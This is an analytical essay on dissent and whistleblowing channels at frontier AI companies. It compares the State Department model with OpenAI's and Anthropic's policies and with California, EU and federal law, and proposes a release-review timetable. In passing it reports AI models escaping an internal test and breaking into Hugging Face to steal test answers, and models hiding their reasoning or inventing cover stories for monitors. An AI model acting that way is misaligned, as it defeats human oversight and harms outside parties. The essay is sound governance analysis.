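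The signers conceded in the fourth principle that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should try it before going public. The Open Forum's leaders had offered Kissinger a similar bargain in 1974.

The engineer who wants two more months of testing before a release that breaks neither the law nor company policy has a policy disagreement, which the letter's principles would cover. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, one of the signers, defined a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it. The engineer has such an argument and would not need evidence that anybody had broken a rule.

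But the signers asked for freedom to speak, and none of the four principles would oblige a company to reply to the engineer or reconsider the release. The Dissent Channel, by contrast, offers a reply in exchange for confidentiality. The signers wanted something different because they did not trust the companies to judge their own conduct and wanted other people to hear the warning.

### Getting companies to publish their rules

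In October 2024, OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal reporting policy. It had opened an anonymous reporting service, the Integrity Line, that April, according to its later announcement, *OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). In the three-page published version, OpenAI (2024) told staff they had a responsibility to report suspected misconduct. Critics objected that OpenAI's lawyers, whose job was to defend the company, also played a large part in handling complaints.

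In July 2025 the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports AI company insiders, began a campaign to get the other companies to publish their policies. More than 35 organisations and individuals signed up. AIWI also wanted companies to publish how many reports they received and what happened to them. One company sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, would not tell Transformer which one because he was still trying to work with the company.

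An AI company employee told the campaigners that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. Diplomats said much the same about how dissent affects assignments and promotions. A written policy can help only if it covers quiet retaliation by managers, and outsiders cannot check whether it does until the company publishes it.

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025 and was the first company to do so without pressure from a regulator or a scandal, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). In response to a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google pointed to its public code of conduct and said that several internal policies covered whistleblowing. By late January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had still not published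 their whistleblowing policies, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Outsiders therefore could not tell what would happen to an engineer's objection at those three companies.

### What OpenAI's staff can challenge

In January 2026, OpenAI replaced its short reporting policy with a 13-page one. The new policy comes closer than any other published company document to giving engineers a hearing. It lets employees, interns and contractors report misconduct, and it treats "AI Safety Concerns" as a separate category (OpenAI, 2026). This category covers any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, including worries about weak safeguards against known risks or gaps in the process for launching a product.

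A concern can qualify even if nobody has broken a rule. The engineer could therefore use the procedure if they want more tests because an undiscovered fault might hurt someone, but a colleague who thought the release was a commercial mistake could not.

OpenAI expects staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first. If that fails, or they are uncomfortable with it, they can go directly to the Compliance team or write anonymously through the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults experts on the subject. Its goal is to find out whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information, not to rule on whether a release is wise.

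Compliance may send the concern to senior leaders, an internal safety group, or the safety committee of OpenAI's board. It may also conclude that the concern is about a "business or policy decision" that the appropriate people have already made or are making. The second outcome is probably more likely for the engineer, because the managers who approved the release presumably knew how long the tests had run and weighed that information differently.

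OpenAI promises less of a response to employees who raise safety concerns than to those who report misconduct. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30 days. AIWI counted these deadlines among the new policy's main improvements, but OpenAI did not include them in the procedure for safety concerns. Under that procedure, OpenAI promises to tell anyone who raises a concern anonymously when the review has ended. Elsewhere in the policy, it says that Compliance will communicate outcomes "to the extent appropriate". AIWI also found no way to appeal.

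In the policy, OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If so, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is reasonable up to a point, since a company that reopened every contested decision would struggle to release anything. But a diplomat can use the Dissent Channel to object to exactly this kind of decision.

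The policy bans retaliation against anyone who reasonably believes that a safety concern needs more attention. The ban covers isolating someone or singling them out, as well as demotion and dismissal. It does not cover "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager with a grudge could describe a poor review as either. The State Department's rules are stricter on this point, because they bar supervisors from mentioning a dissent unfavourably in an evaluation.

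AIWI doubts that an employee could enforce the ban in court. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and their contracts usually preserve that power regardless of internal policy. OpenAI could also rewrite the policy, and no equivalent of the Foreign Service Act protects the engineer.

### Anthropic's three channels and its Risk Reports

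On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic lists three channels through which employees can raise concerns about AI safety. An emergency system handles potentially harmful uses of Anthropic's products. An anonymous channel takes reports that the company has violated its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The third is a "general concern sharing forum" where staff can suggest safety improvements.

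The anonymous channel has the most detailed rules. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, Anthropic promises to investigate every report promptly, document its findings, update the board each quarter and protect staff who make reports from retaliation. Staff can choose between at least two recipients, the executive responsible for the policy and another who does not report to that person. Earlier in the year, Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to its record of changes.

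None of this would help the engineer, because a release that complies with the policy is not a violation. The policy leaves the final judgment about risk to the chief executive and the responsible executive. An employee who thinks these executives judged badly has nothing to report unless the executives also skipped a required step.

The engineer could use the general forum to suggest more testing. Anthropic says that confidentiality protections apply to all three channels, but it does not explain in its public description who reads the forum, whether anyone must reply, or whether a suggestion can delay a release.

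Anthropic's Risk Reports may give its employees a more useful, though less obvious, route. The company publishes one every three to six months and must explain in it whether its models' benefits justify their risks. It asks for internal feedback while preparing each report, and the chief executive receives that feedback with the draft. After the chief executive approves the report, the feedback also goes to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with the power to choose board members. An employee's written criticism can therefore reach the company's leaders, as a dissent message reaches the Secretary of State.

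Still, this is a procedure for reviewing a document. Anthropic looks mainly for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, although an employee could use it to argue that the benefits do not justify the risks. The company does not promise to answer each comment, and the board normally sees the criticism only after the chief executive has decided. Because a new Risk Report does not accompany every release, the engineer's model might already be on sale when Anthropic next asks for feedback. Anthropic does publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but its rules on collecting feedback and sending it to the board are written for Risk Reports.

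Anthropic has also accepted much of the first principle in the 2024 letter. It promises that no agreement with current or former employees will stop them from raising safety concerns in public. OpenAI allows less public criticism. It tells staff they are always free to contact regulators, the police or Congress, but it lists media leaks as misconduct and still forbids staff to disclose trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure.

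No frontier AI developer appears to have published a procedure designed for employees who think a decision was wrong but accept that it was lawful and within company policy. Employees can raise some of these disagreements through OpenAI's safety procedure and Anthropic's feedback process, but neither company is obliged to give them a reasoned reply.

### What the law adds

California was the first American state to pass a whistleblower law specifically for AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a problem to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the authority to deal with it.

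An employee must reasonably believe that the company has violated the Act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Transformer notes that SB 1047, a bill the governor had vetoed a year earlier, defined employees more broadly and set a lower bar for protected information.

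The engineer would probably fail both legal tests. Many engineers do not work on safety incidents, although AIWI found that OpenAI seems to let all its staff use its anonymous channel for reports under the Act. More importantly, the engineer has not found a specific danger and only thinks that further testing of the model might reveal one. If the early testing had shown that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the engineer would have a much stronger case.

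For those it covers, SB 53 requires more than most company policies do. Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and tell their officers and directors about reports every quarter. AIWI observed that OpenAI's January policy included neither the monthly nor the quarterly commitment, though OpenAI might follow them in practice. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the report. Diplomats who suspect that a poor posting was retaliation have no comparable help.

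European Union law protects more people, because the EU's 2019 whistleblowing directive covers job applicants, contractors, shareholders and former staff as well as employees. Since August 2026 the directive has also expressly covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. A company must acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can also report to a public authority, and in late 2025 the EU opened a secure online tool for reports about AI. The directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public faces an imminent danger.

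The directive protects reports of breaches, so a report about a lawful release again falls outside it. But the boundary is less sharp than in California. In the European appendix to its policy, OpenAI says it protects good-faith reports even when it is unclear whether the company has complied with the law. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule as a breach. Since the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, an engineer in Paris might reasonably suspect that ending testing two months too early breached that duty. The same disagreement would then become a legal claim, unless the engineer conceded that the testing met the legal standard.

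Senator Chuck Grassley and six colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Congress had not passed it by late January 2026, according to AIWI. The bill would protect people who tell the government or their employer about lawbreaking, security flaws that might let outsiders steal a model, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Companies could not use contracts to remove these protections.

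Bullock and Arnold illustrate what the bill would add by imagining a company whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that staff consider easy to evade, and misrepresents the test results in public. It is uncertain whether any of this would be illegal, and existing law might not protect an employee who told the government. The bill would protect that employee. But unlike the employee in this example, the engineer has no test result or false public statement to report, and Bullock and Arnold expect that the bill would probably not protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

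| Route | Open to | Subject | Response owed | Protection | Does it cover the engineer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety concerns procedure | Employees, interns and contractors | Possible harm from OpenAI's technology | Notice that the review has ended | Company ban on retaliation | Yes, if the objection is about harm |
| Anthropic's anonymous channel | Employees, board members and apparently some research partners | Violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy | An investigation | Company ban on retaliation | No |
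| Anthropic's general forum | Employees | Suggestions for improving safety | None published | Confidentiality | Probably, as a suggestion |
| SB 53 | Staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic dangers and violations of the Act | Monthly updates on internal reports to large developers | Right to sue | Not without evidence of a specific danger |
| EU directive | Current and former staff, applicants, contractors and others | Breaches of EU law | Acknowledgement in seven days, feedback in three months | Legal ban on retaliation | Only if the engineer reasonably suspects a breach |
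| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former staff | Lawbreaking, security flaws and specific dangers | None | Would ban retaliation | Probably not, and it was not law in January 2026 |

Lawmakers have a good reason not to protect every disagreement. Bullock and Arnold warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees give technical secrets to competitors with impunity. If disagreement alone justified disclosure, a company could hardly make a controversial decision in confidence. But this argument applies to reports that leave the company, and is a much weaker reason not to protect a message from an engineer to the chief executive.

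The existing laws may encourage some people to avoid internal routes. The US Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main law for rewarding financial whistleblowers, does not protect employees from retaliation if they report a securities violation only inside the company. AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers start inside the company, as about three-quarters of those who won SEC awards did, so the figure is less alarming than it looks. But it still gives a cautious employee a reason to consult a lawyer before reporting internally.

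### Letters from staff

Employees with a policy disagreement have often published open letters. Earlier in 2026, nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies not to loosen limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just penalised Anthropic for refusing to let it use Anthropic's models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take Anthropic's place. The signers were trying to influence a lawful business decision before their managers made it, and they did so in public, where customers and competitors could also read the letter.

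A much more prominent letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the test's answers. The signers warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

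SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that 1,134 people, all from companies building advanced AI, signed the open letter on its first day. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported 1,224 signers by the next day. He also reproduced an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that the signers included nearly 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff.

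These numbers are a poor measure of dissent, because the people in charge agreed with the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". The signers also did not ask their own employers to change anything. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) noted that they did not call on any company to slow down at that moment.

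Some signers would have gone further. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment risks at OpenAI, wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development". Carroll published this under their own name, which suggests that OpenAI tolerated considerable open debate about the industry, but this is weaker evidence of how the company would treat an employee who publicly opposed its next product.

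Even with such support from their leaders, many signers hid their names. A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved a copy of the first day's list, in which 267 of the 1,134 signers, or 24 percent, were anonymous. Some may have been worried about harassment by strangers, not about their employers. But if nearly a quarter of signers preferred anonymity when they agreed with their leaders, a larger share would probably want it when objecting to those leaders' decisions.

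Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face incident might have crossed a risk threshold at which OpenAI had promised to pause development. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had. A reporting policy could handle this question more easily than the engineer's disagreement, because an employee who believed that OpenAI had crossed the threshold and carried on could cite a written promise and ask Compliance to check it. An employee who thought OpenAI should pause regardless of the threshold would, like the engineer, have no such promise to cite.

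### Doubts about the strongest models

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by Axios on 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. The story drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some models hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them.

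Employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, some wanted the companies to stop training new models, and others proposed keeping the strongest models for internal use. Several feared executives would put profit before safety, and some said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but they cannot show how many of the companies' thousands of employees share these doubts. Worried people also have more reason to speak to a reporter. The story does show that staff were arguing about the largest decisions their companies face, so neither company had suppressed the debate. Some of them still took the debate to Axios, and an OpenAI employee who disclosed confidential information in doing so would have committed misconduct under company policy.

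OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Anthropic's first point is a serious objection to the proposal to keep models in-house, because the models that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test. Neither company's reply addressed the employees' fear that executives would make the wrong choice.

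The published policies would treat these employees' objections differently. Evidence that a model deceives its monitors is clearly a safety concern at OpenAI, and at Anthropic it belongs in a Risk Report. An OpenAI employee who wanted to stop training could probably file that as a safety concern too, but Compliance could answer that the decision belonged to the company's leaders and that they already knew the risks. An Anthropic employee with the same objection could not use the anonymous channel without alleging a violation. They could raise the objection in the general forum, or wait for the company to ask for comments on its next Risk Report.

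## What a dissent channel inside an AI developer would need

An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who wants two more months of testing still has no promise of a reasoned reply before the model is released. A dissent channel would have to provide that promise.

Nobody appears to have published a complete dissent procedure for a private AI developer, so most of the details have to be inferred from older channels. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) comes closest, using the State Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy as models. It would give technical staff a ruling rather than just a reply, a right of appeal, and a surrogate to argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. But it was designed for a single project, run by the US government, to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people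 at every kind of intellectual work). That project would have no rival companies or shareholders. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) does address private developers, but concentrates on recording who challenged a decision and who overrode the challenge.

### What staff could dispute, and which staff

The State Department's channel excludes most management questions, and the same rule would exclude too much at an AI company. Halving the computing power available to safety testers is a management decision, but it may affect the next model's risks more than the release date does. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they would also record earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor.

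The Hugging Face break-in shows why a dissent channel should cover more than release decisions. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An engineer who wanted to suspend the tests in May would have been disputing a decision unrelated to a release.

A workable scope might therefore cover any decision about training, testing, safeguards, internal use, release or customers that could change a model's risks or uses. Selling a model to an army would qualify, although no panel could settle that dispute. Decisions about subscription prices and individual pay would fall outside the scope. If a message also alleged misconduct, Compliance could investigate the allegation while the channel handled the rest, and one person should track both.

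The State Department also bars contractors and anyone who is not a US citizen from using the Dissent Channel. AI developers recruit researchers from all over the world and pay outside specialists to attack their models, so the same rule would exclude many of the people most likely to notice a problem. Hastings-Woodhouse would let contractors dissent. A company could also extend the right to outside evaluators who work in its offices with an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 that some evaluators would work this way.

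### Chief executive, board or trustee

The direct equivalent of writing to the Secretary of State would be writing to the chief executive, who can postpone a release. But the chief executive may have helped make the disputed decision, as would happen at Anthropic, and would then be reviewing their own work.

The board can overrule the chief executive, but directors depend on managers for most of what they know about the company. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes a team that would give directors independent information and could serve as a trusted contact for whistleblowers, though auditors do not usually do the latter. The same team could run a dissent channel, since it would have less reason to protect the chief executive than the chief executive's own staff would.

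A trustee's independence depends on who can overrule it. After Anthropic filed the disclosure document required before a public share sale, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. He also thought the Trust looked well suited to corporate governance but not to AI safety. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which proposes an oversight board for models that companies use internally, gives a similar warning, citing OpenAI's former board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of the directors left.

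Since each recipient has a weakness, the message could go to all three at once, as the State Department sends copies to five officials. The chief executive would answer it, a safety committee of the board could postpone the decision, and the trustee could question both. Rosenbacke and colleagues would instead move a concern up one step at a time, from a named executive to the board and then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. Directors would then not have to read objections that managers could have settled, but when a release is approaching, the steps would take up time the engineer needs.

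Anthropic already requires both its board and the Trust to approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that competitors' models are dangerous too.

### Four weeks before a release

Suppose the company plans to release its model on 1 March 2027, and the engineer files a dissent on 1 February. Under the State Department's timetable, an acknowledgement would arrive by 3 February. The substantive reply is normally due in 30 to 60 working days, so it would arrive between 16 March and 27 April, about two to eight weeks after the launch. Staff at the embassy in Kabul had the same timing problem in 2021.

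A faster procedure could look like this:

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| Monday 1 February | The engineer files; the chief executive, board committee and trustee get copies |
| Tuesday 2 February | The channel's staff acknowledge the message and appoint two reviewers who did not work on the model |
| Tuesday 9 February | The engineer and the release manager sign a joint statement of what they agree and disagree about |
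| Wednesday 17 February | The reviewers report on the factual questions |
| Monday 22 February | The chief executive replies in writing, with reasons |
| Wednesday 24 February | Last day for the engineer to appeal to the board committee |
| Friday 26 February | The committee allows the release or postpones it |
| Monday 1 March | Planned release |

The idea of a joint statement comes from NASA, and the idea of independent reviewers comes from the NRC. The chief executive's reply would take 14 working days, allowing for a public holiday. The NRC now allows 11 to 21 working days for a decision.

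Two reviewers would each work full time for ten days, and the engineer and the release manager might spend another five days between them. Each dissent would therefore take about 25 days of skilled work, plus computing time for any repeated tests. The limited quality of the review would be a bigger problem. The reviewers could not do two months of testing in two weeks, so they could only look at what longer tests had found in earlier models, estimate the chance that longer tests would find something in this one, and perhaps repeat a few of the most doubtful tests.

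The company would need a rule for late replies, because otherwise a chief executive could defeat the timetable by ignoring it. A late reply could automatically delay the release by up to five working days, unless the board committee waived the delay in writing. In the example, the release would move to 8 March at the latest. The company could allow only one automatic delay per release, so that a group couldn't keep postponing it by filing one objection after another.

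Hastings-Woodhouse goes much further for emergencies, proposing that any member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent danger could stop a training run at once. They might then have to justify the halt within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power. The engineer's doubts about a possible fault would not justify using it.

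### Protecting staff whom the company can dismiss at will

Arthur Purcell, the labour officer in Melbourne, could appeal to a grievance board, but most staff at American AI developers work at will and have no such board.

They may also have much more money at stake. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) notes that frontier AI developers commonly pay staff largely in shares, and that whistleblower laws do not explicitly protect this form of pay, although some precedents allow employees to recover lost shares. If the engineer were due to receive $1 million in shares over the next two years, they would lose all of it if dismissed now. OpenAI's 2024 promise not to take back earned shares would not help, because these shares would not yet have been earned.

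The courts offer a little protection. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that judges in many states stop employers from firing people for reasons that violate clearly established public policy. But even a lawyer often cannot predict whether a judge will apply this rule, and an engineer with a debatable opinion about testing would have a weak claim.

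A contract could protect dissenters better than a manual or a company policy. American law gives employers and employees wide freedom to agree on terms, which is how OpenAI restricted departing staff. A company could use the same freedom to bind itself. It might promise that if it dismissed someone within a year of a dissent for anything other than serious misconduct, they would still receive the shares due over the following 12 months. The engineer would then keep about $500,000. The promise would be safest in the share agreement, which a company normally cannot change to an employee's disadvantage without their consent.

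Someone who expects to lose their job might file a dissent to save their shares. The company could reduce this risk by excluding anyone who had already received a written warning about their work. It could also make an exception for cases where it can prove, to the standard in California's SB 53, that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

To guard against quieter reprisals, the company could copy the State Department's ban on mentioning a dissent unfavourably in evaluations. It could also have someone outside the dissenter's chain of command review their ratings, bonuses and assignments for two years. Diplomats who object to a policy may request a post that it does not affect, according to the Congressional Research Service. A company could offer similar transfers, but only at the dissenter's request, since managers can use a transfer as a punishment.

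Pending federal legislation would help only indirectly. Tech Policy Press' *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right on Its First Try* reports that a broad draft called the Great American AI Act now includes whistleblower protections, as does Senator Grassley's bill. One set of proposals, summarised in the Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, would bar companies from preventing staff from reporting broken public commitments to the government. If that became law and a company ignored a dissent after publicly promising to reply within three weeks, the engineer could report the broken promise.

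### Confidentiality and trade secrets

The State Department's ban on disclosing a dissent has no exception for the author. A company that copied this wording could break the law. LawAI explains that California employers may not adopt policies that prevent staff from reporting violations, and the SEC prohibits agreements that block reports to it. The duty of confidentiality should therefore apply to the people who handle the dissent. The author should be free to contact a regulator or a lawyer, and to criticise the decision in public as long as they don't reveal trade secrets.

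Trade secret law gives the engineer a strong reason to prefer an internal route. Since 2016 a federal statute has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only when they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The engineer suspects no violation, so this protection would probably not apply if they took unreleased test results to a regulator to argue that a lawful release was unwise. Inside the company, they could make the full technical argument to people already entitled to see the evidence. They could put the sensitive details in a separate annex so more people could read the argument.

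The surrogate that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would hide the dissenter's name from the chief executive, unlike the State Department's rules. This would work in a large department. If only three people ran the disputed test, the chief executive could guess who dissented, and the surrogate would often have to go back to the dissenter with technical questions. A company should tell people about this limit on anonymity before they file.

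### Records and an outside reader

Under the State Department's rule for ordinary documents, the deciding official sees any unresolved objection along with the proposal. The same rule would suit a release. The chief executive would read a file containing the engineer's dissent and the reviewers' report before approving the launch. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company could log a real challenge after the decision. The record would then show that managers heard the dissent, but not that it could have changed anything. An automatic timestamp would make such late logging harder.

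In its safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI promises to keep part of such a record by documenting its safety group's decisions and reasoning. Employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendations, with limits for very sensitive information. An engineer could use the summary to write a better-informed dissent, and the company could add the dissent and the reply to the same record.

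Congress has twice forced the State Department to disclose information about a dissent, but no legislature routinely oversees an AI company that way. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to read the complete record. The public would get a summary that names the person who overrode a warning but keeps the name of the person who raised it confidential. All participating developers would pay into a common fund for the supervisors, so that no company could withdraw funding from a supervisor who criticized it.

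A developer could start smaller, by asking the outside reviewers of its risk reports to judge its replies to dissents as well. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review some of its Risk Reports. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, which is too slow for a dissent filed four weeks before launch, so they would usually have to judge the reply afterwards. About once a year, the company also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The checker could easily count late replies to dissents too, but someone with technical knowledge would have to judge whether the replies were adequate.

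### Could someone suing the company demand the dissent?

A company lawyer might advise the engineer to telephone instead of writing, and would have some basis for doing so. In American federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets each side demand documents that are relevant to the case, proportionate to its needs and not privileged. Calling a dissent confidential would not exempt it, although a judge can limit who sees trade secrets. The government can sometimes withhold officials' advice under the deliberative process privilege, but private companies have no equivalent.

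Suppose the model goes on sale on 1 March, somebody uses it to cause serious harm in June, and the victims sue the company for negligence. The dissent could help them show that the company knew about doubts over its testing. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a court can generally treat an employee's statement about their own area of work as a statement by the company, so the rule against hearsay would not keep the dissent out.

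The reply could help the company just as much. If the reviewers had examined the engineer's argument and the chief executive had given sensible reasons for going ahead, the file would be evidence that the company took care. An unanswered warning would look far worse. The legal risk is therefore a reason to answer dissents properly, at least if the company expects to have good answers.

Sending every dissent through the legal department would be a poor way to protect it from disclosure. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers so that the company can obtain legal advice. The privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and a message arguing for more testing mainly offers technical and business advice rather than seeking legal advice. Any privilege would also belong to the company, which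 could use it to stop the engineer who wrote the message from sharing it. The engineer should put any legal question in a separate note to the lawyers.

Deleting old dissents would also be risky, because a company must preserve relevant documents once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and judges can punish deliberate destruction. A fixed retention period would be easier to defend. The engineer can also reduce the danger by separating what they observed from what they suspect, leaving out guesses about colleagues' motives, and avoiding language like David Trask's "just plain stupid," which would have read badly in court.

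Congress could offer stronger protection. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 keeps certain reports about medical errors out of most lawsuits so that hospitals can learn from them. Patients' ordinary medical records remain available. A similar law for AI might encourage frank dissents, but it would deprive victims of evidence that a company had ignored a warning, which the engineer who gave the warning might want them to have.

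### How many messages to expect

Berndt and Holzer count almost nine dissent messages a year between 1972 and 2017. The State Department had about 25,000 Foreign Service and Civil Service employees in 2017, which gives roughly 0.36 messages a year for every 1,000 employees. At that rate, a company with 4,000 staff would receive one or two a year. In a year as busy as 1977, when diplomats sent 33, the company would receive about five.

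This estimate is weak because it divides a 45-year average by one year's staff and leaves out the USAID employees who could also send messages. It counts a message from 1,000 people the same as a message from one. If fear kept some State Department employees from using their channel, a better one might attract many more messages.

The NRC is a more relevant comparison because its staff argue about technical safety. Between 2010 and 2018, they filed about 18 formal objections of all kinds a year. The agency had between 3,000 and 4,000 employees, so a company of 4,000 with the same rate would receive about 20 a year. At 25 working days each, 20 dissents would take 500 days, the work of a little over two full-time employees. The company could handle even several times that number. It would have more trouble finding qualified reviewers who had not worked on the model.

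### Objections from inside the company

Some staff would expect the channel to give them an outlet but change nothing. Many federal employees told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach that their agencies' channels were a waste of time, and Gurman thinks the State Department's channel mainly keeps dissent contained. The problem could be worse in a company, because executives could cite the channel to regulators as proof that they listen. A deadline before the release and a committee with the power to postpone it would give the engineer more than any diplomat has, but the committee might never use that power. If the company rejected 20 dissents in a row, an outsider would have to read the replies to tell whether it had been right each time.

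Hundreds of colleagues can debate a release in an internal chat without anyone being obliged to answer the best argument. A dissent channel could therefore help even where AI researchers already argue openly, though some would say they have no need of one. Berndt and Holzer agree that most dissent should happen in ordinary memos and meetings. If open debate works well, few people will use the channel and it will take little work to run. The company would have to stop managers from getting rid of ordinary objections by sending them there, as Samuel Peale's ambassador did in 1975.

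Transformer reports that executives fear making their companies unmanageable, and they will also say that a company in a race cannot wait. Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers pause while careless ones continue. That may be a good reason to reject the engineer's request for two more months, and the chief executive could give it in the reply. It is a much weaker reason to refuse three weeks of review that can run alongside the final preparations for launch. The automatic one-week delay is a real concession, since a rival could release its own model in that time.

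Nothing fully removes the fear that colleagues will mark a dissenter as disloyal. Diplomats lose no money when the Secretary changes a policy, but the engineer's colleagues own shares and could lose money if a launch is postponed. Hastings-Woodhouse and Rosenbacke et al. both cite the cord that any worker on a Toyota production line can pull to stop the line. Workers pull it routinely, often for small faults, so nobody stands out for doing it, but a person who files one of two dissents in a year certainly would. It might help if respected senior researchers used the channel first, and if the company accepted objections to minor decisions as well as major ones.

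### How an outsider could judge it

The Congressional Research Service found the Dissent Channel's effect on policy hard to assess because the State Department does not publish the messages. An AI developer could keep its own dissent messages private and still avoid this problem by letting an outsider calculate a few measures from the complete files.

| Measure | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
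|---|---|---|
| Replies sent on time | Whether the company keeps its simplest promise | A prompt reply can be empty |
| Decisions changed before they took effect | Whether objections have any influence | Managers can count trivial changes |
| Replies that answer the main argument | Whether anyone considered the objection seriously | The result depends on who judges |
| Rejected warnings that later proved correct | Whether the company dismisses good arguments | Some dangers take years to appear |
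| Dissenters' pay, promotions and departures after two years | Quiet reprisals | Unhappy people often leave anyway |
| Staff who say they would use the channel | Whether a low count reflects fear | Frightened staff may not answer honestly |

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is a better measure of control than the number of times somebody stopped a project. It is probably the best single measure for a dissent channel too, but a company should not aim for a high figure, because it ought to reject most dissents if its original decisions are good.

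The career figures would be especially hard to interpret because so few people would dissent. Suppose six people dissent over three years and two of them leave within a year of dissenting. If 10 percent of all staff normally leave each year, there is about an 11 percent chance that at least two of the six would leave even without reprisal. The departures would therefore not prove reprisal, but they would be unusual enough that the outsider would have to interview the people who left. The outsider could then publish a conclusion covering several years so that readers could not identify them.
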